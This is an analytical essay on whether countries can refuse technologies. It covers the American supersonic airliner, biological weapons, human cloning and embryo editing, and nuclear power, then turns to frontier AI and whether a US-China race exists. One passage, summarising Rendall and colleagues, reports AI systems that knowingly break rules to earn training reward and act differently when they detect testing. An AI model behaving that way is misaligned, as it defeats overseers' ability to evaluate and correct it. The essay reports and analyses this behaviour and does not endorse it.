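In March 1971 the US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner, although Britain, France and the Soviet Union were already test-flying theirs. According to the adaptation argument, somebody else will build a refused technology anyway (premise 1), and holding back changes nothing (premise 3) except to leave the country that refused worse off. Past refusals allow a rough check of this argument by showing what rivals did, what the refusing country lost and how long the refusal lasted.

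People remember the supersonic airliner, biological weapons, human cloning and German nuclear power partly because somebody refused them. So these cases can show that refusal is possible, but not how often countries manage it.

### The American supersonic airliner

In June 1963, the day after Pan Am moved to buy Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing together, President John F. Kennedy called for an American one that would be better than any other country's. He acknowledged that competition from across the Atlantic had spurred him, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. Over the next eight years the government spent nearly $1 billion on design and development, according to *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book about scientists in American politics. Airlines ordered 122 of the planes before Boeing had built one.

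Supporters of the American supersonic transport (SST) argued mainly from national prestige. According to a March 1971 news report in the newspaper archive Papers Past, they said the United States had to stay dominant in civil aviation and prevent more unemployment in an aerospace industry already in recession. Opponents said that a fleet of supersonic planes would alter the upper atmosphere, let through more ultraviolet radiation and cause more skin cancer. The House voted against further funding. Time's *How the SST Died* recounts that President Richard Nixon telephoned a wavering Republican senator before the Senate vote to plead for the plane, but the Senate rejected the funding by 51 votes to 46.

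Time's *The Troubled Blue Yonder*, published after the vote, suggested that competition might well force a future Congress to revive the American plane. Airlines were due to start flying passengers on Concorde in 1974 and on the Soviet Tu-144 at about the same time.

The United States cancelled its supersonic airliner while Britain and France were developing Concorde and the Soviet Union was developing the Tu-144. Both foreign planes entered service in the mid-1970s and needed massive subsidies. According to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*, their makers built only 20 Concordes and 17 Tu-144s. Air France and British Airways took seven Concordes each, and the other six never carried a passenger. HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State, attributes 7,500 layoffs in Seattle to the American cancellation. But the United States did not lose a valuable market, and no American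 company has put a supersonic airliner into service since.

Premise 1 held, because other countries built the aircraft. Premise 3 held up much less well, because opponents had worried about the effect of a large fleet and only 37 planes were built. The vote in Congress was only one reason for the small number. Fuel became far more expensive after 1973, and that year the United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land, which closed many of the best routes to supersonic airliners from any country. The ban was still in place in June 2025, when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it. Because the United States had the largest air travel market, it could affect how many supersonic planes its rivals sold, even though it could not stop them from building the planes.

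### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are a harder test than an airliner, which is a luxury, because a rival's weapons could kill a country's citizens. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) dropped the customary phrase "chemical and biological warfare" and treated the two programmes separately. Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation but gave up biological weapons altogether and limited biological research to defence.

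The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep an offensive option in case the Soviet Union had one. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that germ weapons added little to the security of a country with nuclear weapons. He also thought that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. If he was right about that, premise 3 was false, because some rivals would not have done the same work without American research to learn from.

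The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes disguised as civilian drug research centres. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government did not admit the leak until 1992.

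For about two decades the Soviet Union had a large arsenal of biological weapons and the United States had none, which supports the fear that a rival will sign an agreement and then cheat. Yet Soviet leaders seem to have gained no victory or concession from the arsenal, and it is hard to find anything the United States lost by complying. Soviet leaders could hardly have threatened anyone with weapons they denied having. The Americans may also have been lucky, since the Soviet Union could have used the weapons if a war had broken out in those years.

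The United States has gone 57 years without an offensive biological weapons programme. More than 180 countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, though the US government believes that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes. The Soviet Union cheated on a very large scale, but this did not lead the United States to restart its own programme.

### Cloned and gene-edited people

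In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. People who wanted to clone humans appealed to reproductive freedom or hoped for a new treatment for infertility, according to *The global governance of human cloning*. Legislators mostly opposed human cloning. *Variations and voids* quotes a Canadian senator who said in 2004 that "the immense majority" of countries with recent cloning laws banned it both for reproduction and for research. The United Nations adopted a declaration against human cloning in 2005, but the vote was divided and the declaration was not legally binding, according to *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*. Nearly thirty years after Dolly's announcement, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person.

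The restraint on heritable gene editing has come closer to failing. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, a change the children can pass on. Chinese guidelines already prohibited such work, according to *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology*, but they did not stop him.

A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. In 2021, as *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China* describes, China amended its criminal law to cover unethical gene editing and the cloning of human embryos. China thus made work like his legally riskier, whereas a simple race argument would predict that it would treat him as a national pioneer.

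Scientists elsewhere condemned him too, but not all of them wanted a permanent ban. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* records that the organisers of a summit in Hong Kong said the risks were too great for clinical trials, but in the same statement called for a "rigorous, responsible" path towards such trials. National laws are often stricter. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* reports that 75 of 106 countries surveyed prohibit heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly permits it. In the United States, Congress has for roughly a decade attached a rider of about a hundred words to its annual spending bills that prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos.

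That restraint is now under pressure from companies more than from rival states. In 2025, reporters linked three start-ups to embryo editing, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). One, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one founder, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. In June, *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (Knoepfler, 2026) called for a temporary moratorium after a Columbia University laboratory reported editing human embryos with a more precise method. Other scientists feared that such work could "open the floodgates", according to *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026). *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported that by September Origin Genomics was arguing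 that the ban might need to be reconsidered.

Tie told NPR (2025) that she wanted hers to be the company that "does this in the light". The remark suggests that somebody else would otherwise do it in secret, which is a version of the argument that abstaining is futile. Some people might. Stein (2025) reported that He Jiankui has vowed to resume his work, and Undark describes a speaker at a 2025 conference in California who suggested implanting edited embryos abroad and thought it could be done in 12 to 24 months with good funding. Three professional societies, however, estimated that it would take much more than a decade just to understand the risks.

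For now, countries give up little by banning heritable embryo editing. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. Editing would help when every embryo would inherit the disease, which one estimate cited by Undark puts at fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. India may have up to 200 such couples affected by one blood disorder, and sub-Saharan Africa potentially has thousands affected by sickle cell disease.

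Enhancement would be a stronger temptation. The same conference speaker argued that it is the only real use for heritable editing, because screening already deals with nearly all disease. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects that if some parents edited their children, others would follow because they felt they had to. Dafoe's mechanism would then apply to families. But experts doubt that anyone can edit a trait as complicated as intelligence, because it depends on many genes and on the child's surroundings. The restraint has therefore not yet been tested by a product that ambitious parents would really want.

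The determinist can claim partial support for premise 1, because somebody did edit human embryos and start pregnancies with them despite the rules. However, He Jiankui's experiments produced three children, and no other births from edited embryos have come to light in the eight years since. This counts against replaceability, which requires a second scientist to do the same thing at about the same time.

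### Nuclear power in three neighbouring countries

France, Germany and Denmark could all build nuclear reactors, but they made different choices. After the oil shock of 1973, France, which had little oil of its own, ordered dozens of reactors. Denmark depended even more heavily on imported oil and had plans for reactors, but a popular movement opposed them, and in 1985 parliament removed nuclear power from the country's energy planning. West Germany built many reactors. Around the turn of the century, a German government agreed to phase them out. A later government gave them more time in 2010, then decided to close them after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011.

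| | Nuclear share of electricity generated in 2000 | Share now |
|---|---|---|
| France | over three quarters | about two thirds |
| Germany | about 30% | none since April 2023 |
| Denmark | none | none |

Opponents of abstaining from nuclear power had a good argument that Denmark's refusal gave up the benefits while keeping much of the danger. Fallout can cross borders, and Sweden had built a nuclear plant at Barsebäck, about 20 kilometres across the water from Copenhagen. Denmark and Germany also import electricity, some of it from their neighbours' reactors. But Danes protested against Barsebäck for years, adding to the pressure on Sweden, which closed the plant's two reactors in 1999 and 2005.

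AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, estimates in *Incentivized technologies not pursued* that countries which held back from nuclear power gave up between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, and between 1,000 and 10,000 lives. The deaths come mostly from the smoke of coal and other fuels burned instead. The group's summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, gives tens of billions of dollars a year in some cases, so both figures are rough.

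Denmark's policy against nuclear power has lasted about 40 years, though its government began studying newer kinds of reactor in 2025. Germany's policy is more recent but harder to reverse, because the operators are dismantling their plants.

Nuclear power is the only one of the four refused technologies that plainly works, but it also involved the least pressure from rivals. A country without reactors can buy electricity from its neighbours or burn other fuels, and cheap nuclear power did not make France a military threat. Germany and Denmark show that rich democracies can give up a useful technology at considerable cost, but not that they would do so if their security seemed to depend on it.

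### AI Impacts' list of resisted temptations

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* set out to collect cases of this kind systematically. It counts a case if some actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back out of concern for harms that would not directly affect that actor. The definition deliberately excludes companies that drop a product because it will lose money and governments that give up a weapon because they have no use for it.

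By October 2023, when the group last changed its list, one of its researchers, Jeffrey Heninger, had investigated three cases, including nuclear power. The group thought 11 more were plausible but had not looked into them, including biological weapons and human genetic engineering. The supersonic airliner is not on the list. It might well fail the test, since Congress had to consider what the plane would cost taxpayers. Nixon's decision on germ weapons might fail too, because he thought the country was better off without them.

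The two other cases investigated involve even larger sums. One is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that this could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by reducing global warming, and might cost only a thousandth as much. Yet the countries that would gain most have not tried it, and opposition from scientists and campaigners has blocked even small experiments. Much of the restraint came from a taboo among researchers. In 2006 a prominent journal editor broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. This suggests that a few respected people can hold back research in a young field, and that any one of them may be able to end the restraint.

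The remaining case is human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts thinks they might have brought forward covid vaccines by more than a month. It estimates the value as at least $1 trillion and 100,000 lives in its list, but as "billions or trillions of dollars" and many thousands of lives in its summary. Researchers ran the first covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several conventionally tested vaccines.

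AI Impacts attributes this partly to regulators' incentives. People blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but rarely for refusing something that would have gone well. Whether or not this is good for patients, it makes refusals last, because regulators don't share in the profits from what they approve.

AI Impacts warns that its summary of these findings sounds more confident than its author is. Its biggest concern is that a technology can be worth a fortune to the world without being worth much to anyone in a position to use it. Pfizer could not have charged the world for a month of normal life, and if a country cooled the planet, most of the benefit would go to others. If nobody could collect the trillions these technologies were worth, the incentive to pursue them was much smaller. The AI policy researcher Matthijs Maas began a broader survey of technological restraint,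 which sorts cases by whether one actor chose to hold back, several did so together, or an outsider forced them to. It was also unfinished when he described it. For now, one researcher's three case studies can establish that societies sometimes forgo a technology despite large incentives, but not much about how often.

### Were the refused technologies any use?

A determinist can reply that countries give up only technologies they do not much need. On the whole, the record fits a narrower rule from Barnett and colleagues, that no government can forgo a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages. The supersonic airliner lost money. Biological weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear weapons. A cloned or edited child takes twenty years to grow up, so any advantage would come slowly. Germany had coal and gas to use in place of nuclear power. In none of these four cases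 did capable rivals knowingly give up a quick and decisive advantage.

Challenge trials are harder to reconcile with the rule. Their benefits would have come within months, and a government could have gained a good share of them by reopening its own economy early. Several governments were competing to have a vaccine first, yet none ran such a trial in time. A determinist could answer that a month's head start is not overwhelming, or that the trials would have saved less time than AI Impacts thinks. Either answer could be right, but governments held back here under much more time pressure than they ever faced over nuclear power.

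A technology's value is also clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. In the 1960s Kennedy and much of the airline industry expected supersonic planes to be very important. Some economists thought the planes would lose money, and they were right, but a senator in 1971 had to choose between the two forecasts. If Congress had accepted a rival's progress as proof of the plane's value, it would have spent much more money and lost it, as Britain and France did. People now confidently predict the advantage that a lead in AI will bring. Those predictions may be much better founded, but a government can't use a rule about overwhelming advantages to determine whether it is facing one.

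Refusing a technology can also keep it expensive, because the cost of a new technology usually falls by a constant fraction each time the total amount built doubles. If the fraction is 20 per cent, a cost of $100 falls to about $33 after five doublings, but if opposition stops construction after one, it stays at $80. Someone comparing that with a $50 alternative will conclude that the technology was never competitive, although further construction would have made it much cheaper than the alternative. AI Impacts thinks that something like this happened to nuclear power. Reactors were getting cheaper in the usual way until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition raised costs and slowed building, so engineers had fewer chances to learn. It attributes a tenfold increase in American construction costs to safety rules. Badly run projects probably account for some of that increase, but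 the general point is sound. With solar and wind power, by contrast, early buyers paid for the production that brought costs down.

To test the rule fairly, we therefore have to consider what informed people expected at the time, and what the technology might have become with as much money and practice as its competitors had. By that standard, the airliner and nuclear power both looked much more tempting when countries turned away from them than they do in retrospect. Neither looked decisive, though. The closest thing to an exception is the few countries that could have built an atomic bomb but did not, and most of them had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them.

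### Conditions that favour restraint, and frontier AI

Some features of a technology made it easier to refuse. Frontier AI has a few of them.

| What helped | Where it helped | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities that are hard to hide | Nuclear power | Mostly present: training takes enormous data centres |
| Few suppliers | Gene editing, to a degree | Present for advanced chips, absent for models already published |
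| Moral revulsion | Cloning, gene editing, biological weapons | Weak |
| Poor returns for whoever goes ahead | Supersonic airliner, biological weapons | Absent so far |
| One body that can say no | Supersonic airliner, biological weapons | Mostly absent |

Data centres for training the largest models use as much electricity as a city, and anybody with satellite pictures can find them, but finding out what runs inside is harder. AI Impacts notes that a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognise, whereas a data centre training a powerful model may look just like one updating a search engine. The Soviet germ weapons programme hid behind drug research because the two kinds of work looked alike. Counting data centres would therefore help only if inspectors could also check what the computers were doing.

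Supply is more concentrated in AI than in any of the four historical cases. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The nearest historical parallel is the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses two of the more precise methods of gene editing and forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes. That condition binds companies, but non-profit laboratories do not need a written licence for their own research. Similarly, control over chips can limit who trains the next frontier model, but it does not restrict models that developers have already released for anyone to download.

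Moral revulsion was a major reason for restraint in the biological cases, and AI arouses much less of it. An oil executive who paid to dim the sun to protect his business would seem like a James Bond villain, as AI Impacts puts it, while someone who builds a more capable chatbot is admired and well paid. Taboos also work best on a young field, and AI already has a vast research literature and many people who have built careers on it. A narrower norm may be more realistic. Few people object to nuclear engineers, but almost everyone would be appalled by a company that built a reactor without a safety licence, and AI Impacts hopes that people could come to feel the same about building dangerous AI in defiance of rules. That requires rules clear enough for a breach to be obvious, and such rules are hard to write for something as loosely defined as AI.

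The biggest difference between AI and the technologies that societies have refused is the financial return. Investors and customers are already paying for frontier AI, and much of the money reaches the companies that build it, which was not true of cooling the planet or speeding up vaccine trials. This strongly supports the determinist's argument. Poor returns made it easy to give up Concorde's American rival, but anyone who wants restraint in AI will have to overcome a financial incentive that most successful refusals never faced.

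Governments can more easily refuse a technology when they fund it. Congress could end the supersonic airliner by not voting for more money, and a president could end the biological weapons programme because the government was its only customer. Private investors fund most American frontier AI, so a legislature that wants to slow it has to pass a new law against the wishes of rich companies, which is much harder than letting a budget lapse. Even the American barrier to embryo editing is a rider to spending bills that would lapse if its supporters failed to renew it each year.

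AI Impacts is unsure whether limits on the use of AI would slow its development the way limits on building reactors slowed nuclear power. A laboratory can improve a model a good deal before releasing it to the public. But companies fund part of their research with revenue from customers and learn from how people use their products, so restrictions on use would probably slow development somewhat.

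Past bans were also broken, but the harm was survivable. He Jiankui broke the rule on gene editing, and three children were born with edited genes. The Soviet germ weapons programme violated a treaty for almost twenty years, and its worst known accident killed dozens of people in one city. Two nuclear power plants are about twice as dangerous as one, so the world faces roughly half the risk if half the countries refuse to build them. AI Impacts points out that the danger from AI may not add up in this way, because one sufficiently powerful system might threaten everyone. If so, a ban that held only as well as the ban on germ weapons, with most countries complying and one large power cheating, would not be good enough.

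## Whether the rival is racing, and whether saying so makes it race

The race argument assumes that the rival is racing, and governments have been wrong about this before. Twice in the twentieth century, the United States raced against a rival that turned out to be far behind.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

Anyone who followed physics in 1939 had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission a few months earlier, Werner Heisenberg was still working in Germany, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. But in 1942 the German army concluded that no bomb would be ready in time to affect the war, and it handed the research to civilians, who kept trying to build a reactor but never got one to sustain a chain reaction. The Allies knew little of this, and the American project grew to employ more than 100,000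 people.

In November 1944 Allied troops took Strasbourg, where the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had been working. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an American mission investigating German nuclear research, read the papers Weizsäcker had left behind and concluded that Germany had no bomb and could not build one soon. Goudsmit later recalled that when he told an officer how wonderful it was that the United States would not have to use its own bomb, the officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

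Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project only because he feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Late in 1944 the head of his team told him that the Germans had apparently given up. Rotblat asked to leave, and left on Christmas Eve. He seems to have been the only scientist who quit for that reason before the bomb was ready. He later recalled that some colleagues stayed because they wanted to find out whether it would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they worried about their careers.

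Fear of Germany was a good reason to start the Manhattan Project. But by the time news arrived that Germany had dropped out of the race, the project had its own staff, factories and purposes, and the news changed almost nothing. A government that speeds up AI development because of a rival would therefore be wise to decide in advance what evidence would make it slow down.

The second mistake began after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles ready in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. In September 1961, helped by photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25. Historians now usually put the number at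 four, at a time when the United States had several dozen.

The early estimates described what Soviet factories could produce if the leadership gave missiles priority, and American spy planes had photographed too little of the country to check them. Rivals can also exaggerate their strength instead of hiding it, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, which made the problem worse.

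Kennedy's defence secretary told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no missile gap, but the administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 it announced that the United States was far ahead. The next year Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, and the race that American politicians had imagined in 1958 had become real. The false alarm doesn't explain all of the Soviet build-up, because Khrushchev's humiliation over Cuba and the ambitions of the Soviet armed forces also contributed to it.

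### China's aims

The best-known critic of the idea that the United States is racing China to AGI is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his view that the story of a race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and largely remains one. He does not deny that the two countries compete, but he argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he sees little sign that China's government is trying to reach AGI first and turn it into lasting dominance. Writing in The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near. They argued that the companies racing towards it were American and were racing each other.

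Chinese policy documents largely support him. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which one of his co-authors wrote in May 2026, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It mainly aims to spread AI through the country's industries to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan that China released in March 2026 does mention general AI, but promises only to "explore development paths" for it. The government has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a state-led attempt at AGI would require.

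The American story has some awkward origins. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. But Washington had grounds for concern, because China published a plan that same year to become a world leader in AI by 2030. As far as anyone can tell from public evidence, it is fair to call a Chinese sprint to superintelligence "fiction", but not China's broader ambition in AI.

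That ambition extends to military uses. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) notes that President Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and that the Chinese armed forces are pursuing intelligent unmanned vehicles and weapons. Amadori and colleagues add that the government has announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, in AI and robotics. They also cite reports that Chinese AI leaders were warned not to travel to the United States, for fear that they would have to give up secrets. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's head has called it the company's main objective. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) treats the race as a fact and describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, restrained only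 by money and physics.

Most of this is what one would expect of a country that wants AI for its industry and army without depending on America. Such competition can be dangerous, but it is not a race to build superintelligence. Spending is better evidence of intent than speeches, and by May 2026 Zhipu had raised a total of around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also publish the weights of strong models for anyone to download and run. A government that expected a few months' lead to decide the world's future would be unlikely to allow that.

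The low spending may instead reflect a shortage of advanced chips and capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have less of both. If that shortage is all that holds them back, they might spend more once they have the chips. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote much of the research behind the evidence against a race, so several articles that agree with him are closer to one well-informed opinion than to independent findings.

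### How far ahead the United States is

Measures of the gap between American and Chinese models vary widely. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent. Two months later, 祁's essay *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American models pulled ahead again?", 2026) described the latest index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with 47, 28 per cent lower.

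China appeared to fall so far behind in two months at least partly because Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research and more unpublished questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old version. 祁 thinks the new index is the better guide because it tests whether a model can work alone for a long time on hard problems. That seems right, since a test cannot reveal a large difference between the best models when they all answer nearly every question correctly.

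A percentage can also mean little by itself. Abiri cites Stanford University's finding that the American lead on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Arena ratings work like chess ratings. If one model is rated *d* points higher than another, people should prefer its answer with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). With ratings of around 1,400, a lead of 1.7 per cent is about 24 points, so people would choose the American answer roughly 53 times in 100. The two models were nearly tied on the questions people ask chatbots, but this is weak evidence about which would be better at designing a weapon or running a laboratory.

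Measuring the gap in months avoids some of these problems. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and blamed export controls and an American crackdown on distillation. The gap in computing power is much wider. According to an estimate Abiri cites, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China in 2025.

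A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could widen both gaps. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in data centres abroad. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely.

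If a laboratory releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average, and if it releases one every year, the average is six months. So if Moonshot is right, the longer wait between releases would by itself add about three months to its average lag. Licences and better Chinese chips could reduce the effect, and a laboratory short of chips may find ways to do more with each one, as DeepSeek did.

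### What it means to lead

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) lists a dozen ways for a country to lead in AI, including cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing and the ability to build AI into institutions. Different countries can hold these leads at the same time. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China uses AI in more factories, hospitals and cars.

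Bauschard was answering Dario Amodei, who had warned that China could use a lead in AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But turning a better model into drones also takes minerals, factories, electricity and trained crews. He thinks the useful question is whether one side can do something to the other that the other can't prevent. If China could break into American weapons systems and the Americans could neither detect nor repair the damage, that would be a serious lead regardless of the general rankings.

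People who think a small lead could be decisive usually have in mind a mechanism that Amadori and colleagues describe in steps. First, AI systems take over AI research, so progress is no longer limited by the number of human experts. The leader's systems then improve faster than its rivals', and the gap grows. Finally, the leader uses its systems to invent weapons, such as a missile defence that makes its rivals' nuclear weapons useless, and can disarm them with little harm to itself.

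This argument depends heavily on the speed of progress. If a laboratory's research ability doubles every *T* months and its rival is *L* months behind, the laboratory is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the rival. When ability doubles once a year, a six-month lead makes the laboratory about 1.4 times as capable. If AI researchers shorten the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. Nobody knows whether progress can get that fast, because experiments also need chips and electricity. But anyone who expects it to can consistently believe that today's gap hardly matters and that a gap of the same length will soon matter enormously.

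Even a large research lead gives a country power only if it lasts long enough. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence, and doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly on it any more than it could on the bomb. The American nuclear monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949, and the United States did not manage to use it to control the Soviet Union. A challenger could also come from any of many Chinese companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American companies against dozens of strong Chinese ones.

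### How a race can start by mistake

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind, and both can end up less safe. This can happen even if neither wants a conflict, because neither can tell whether the other's preparations are defensive. AI makes this especially hard to tell, since a state can use the same model to find flaws to repair or to exploit.

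Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this to the United States and China. They think an American attempt to reach superintelligence first would carry three risks: the United States could lose, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of AI altogether.

They treat the first risk briefly. At most one side can win, and nothing guarantees that it would be the United States.

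Rendall and colleagues argue in more detail that an AI race could lead to war. States have sometimes attacked a rival because they feared it would soon be too strong, and in an AI race that fear would be hard to dispel. Satellites settled the argument over the missile gap because missiles can be counted, but AI capability cannot be counted that way, so two governments could look at the same evidence and both believe they would win a war. A race might also lead governments to hand more military decisions to machines, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues admit that many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over its data centres. They still think a government might take that risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

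For the third risk, they point to current AI systems that knowingly break rules to earn a reward in training, or that behave differently when they can tell someone is testing them. They expect a race to take time and money away from fixing such problems and to make the two countries less willing to cooperate on them. The people best placed to notice a dangerous system would also have the strongest reasons to go ahead with it.

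They do not think this race has begun between the two governments. They see much less secrecy and much looser controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they say China is not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. A secret programme, however, would look the same from outside. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips for China, which a government determined to win at any cost would not do. The rule of 19 November went in the opposite direction. Two of the three, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had reached the same conclusion a year earlier in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which also relies heavily on Ó hÉigeartaigh for the claim about China.

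Their larger worry is that American talk of a race will start one. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage American projects before the advantage became permanent. A lead that Washington considers safe could therefore prompt Beijing to act while it still can. The research firm Rhodium Group describes a similar spiral, in which American restrictions on Chinese AI lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan, and the United States responds with harsher measures.

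Evidence that race talk has already changed Chinese policy is much weaker. The most direct example is an anecdote in Transformer's article. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, whose first line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. One would expect a security dilemma to begin this way, with cautious people on each side losing arguments at home, but one person's remark cannot establish that it has begun. Export controls may also have affected Chinese thinking more than anything American officials said.

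### The race as an argument against regulation

Talk of a race has had a clearer effect on American debates about regulation. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the reasoning that a country should give up safety rules now so that it can win, then make rules later from a position of strength. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without burdening developers with "European-style regulations". That year Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not pass. Mark Zuckerberg had prepared a similar argument for his 2018 Senate testimony, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

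Abiri sees a milder version in Beijing. China's draft rules for generative AI would have required a licence before any service could launch. The final rules, in July 2023, dropped this requirement but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. When either government relaxes its rules, it gives the other a reason to do the same. Abiri calls the result mutually assured deregulation.

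He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and getting there first makes the country safer.

He argues that a lead is unlikely to last because AI capabilities spread quickly. Matching GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, cost $4.6 million that year but only $450,000 two years later. Researchers take their know-how to new jobs, companies publish some models, and others leak. The results from late 2026 suggest that he was too confident that the gap would keep closing. Even so, a nine-month lead is not the lasting advantage that is supposed to justify the sacrifice.

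His evidence that rules do little to hold companies back is weaker. He reports that British financial companies which tested products under a regulator's supervision reached the market faster and raised more money. But the regulator chose which companies to admit and may have picked those most likely to succeed. His Chinese examples also conflict. He writes that most leading Chinese models cleared the official checks within weeks, but that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months. A six-month delay matters a great deal if leads last only nine months. So the stronger his evidence that leads are short, the more carefully a government has to design its rules to avoid long delays.

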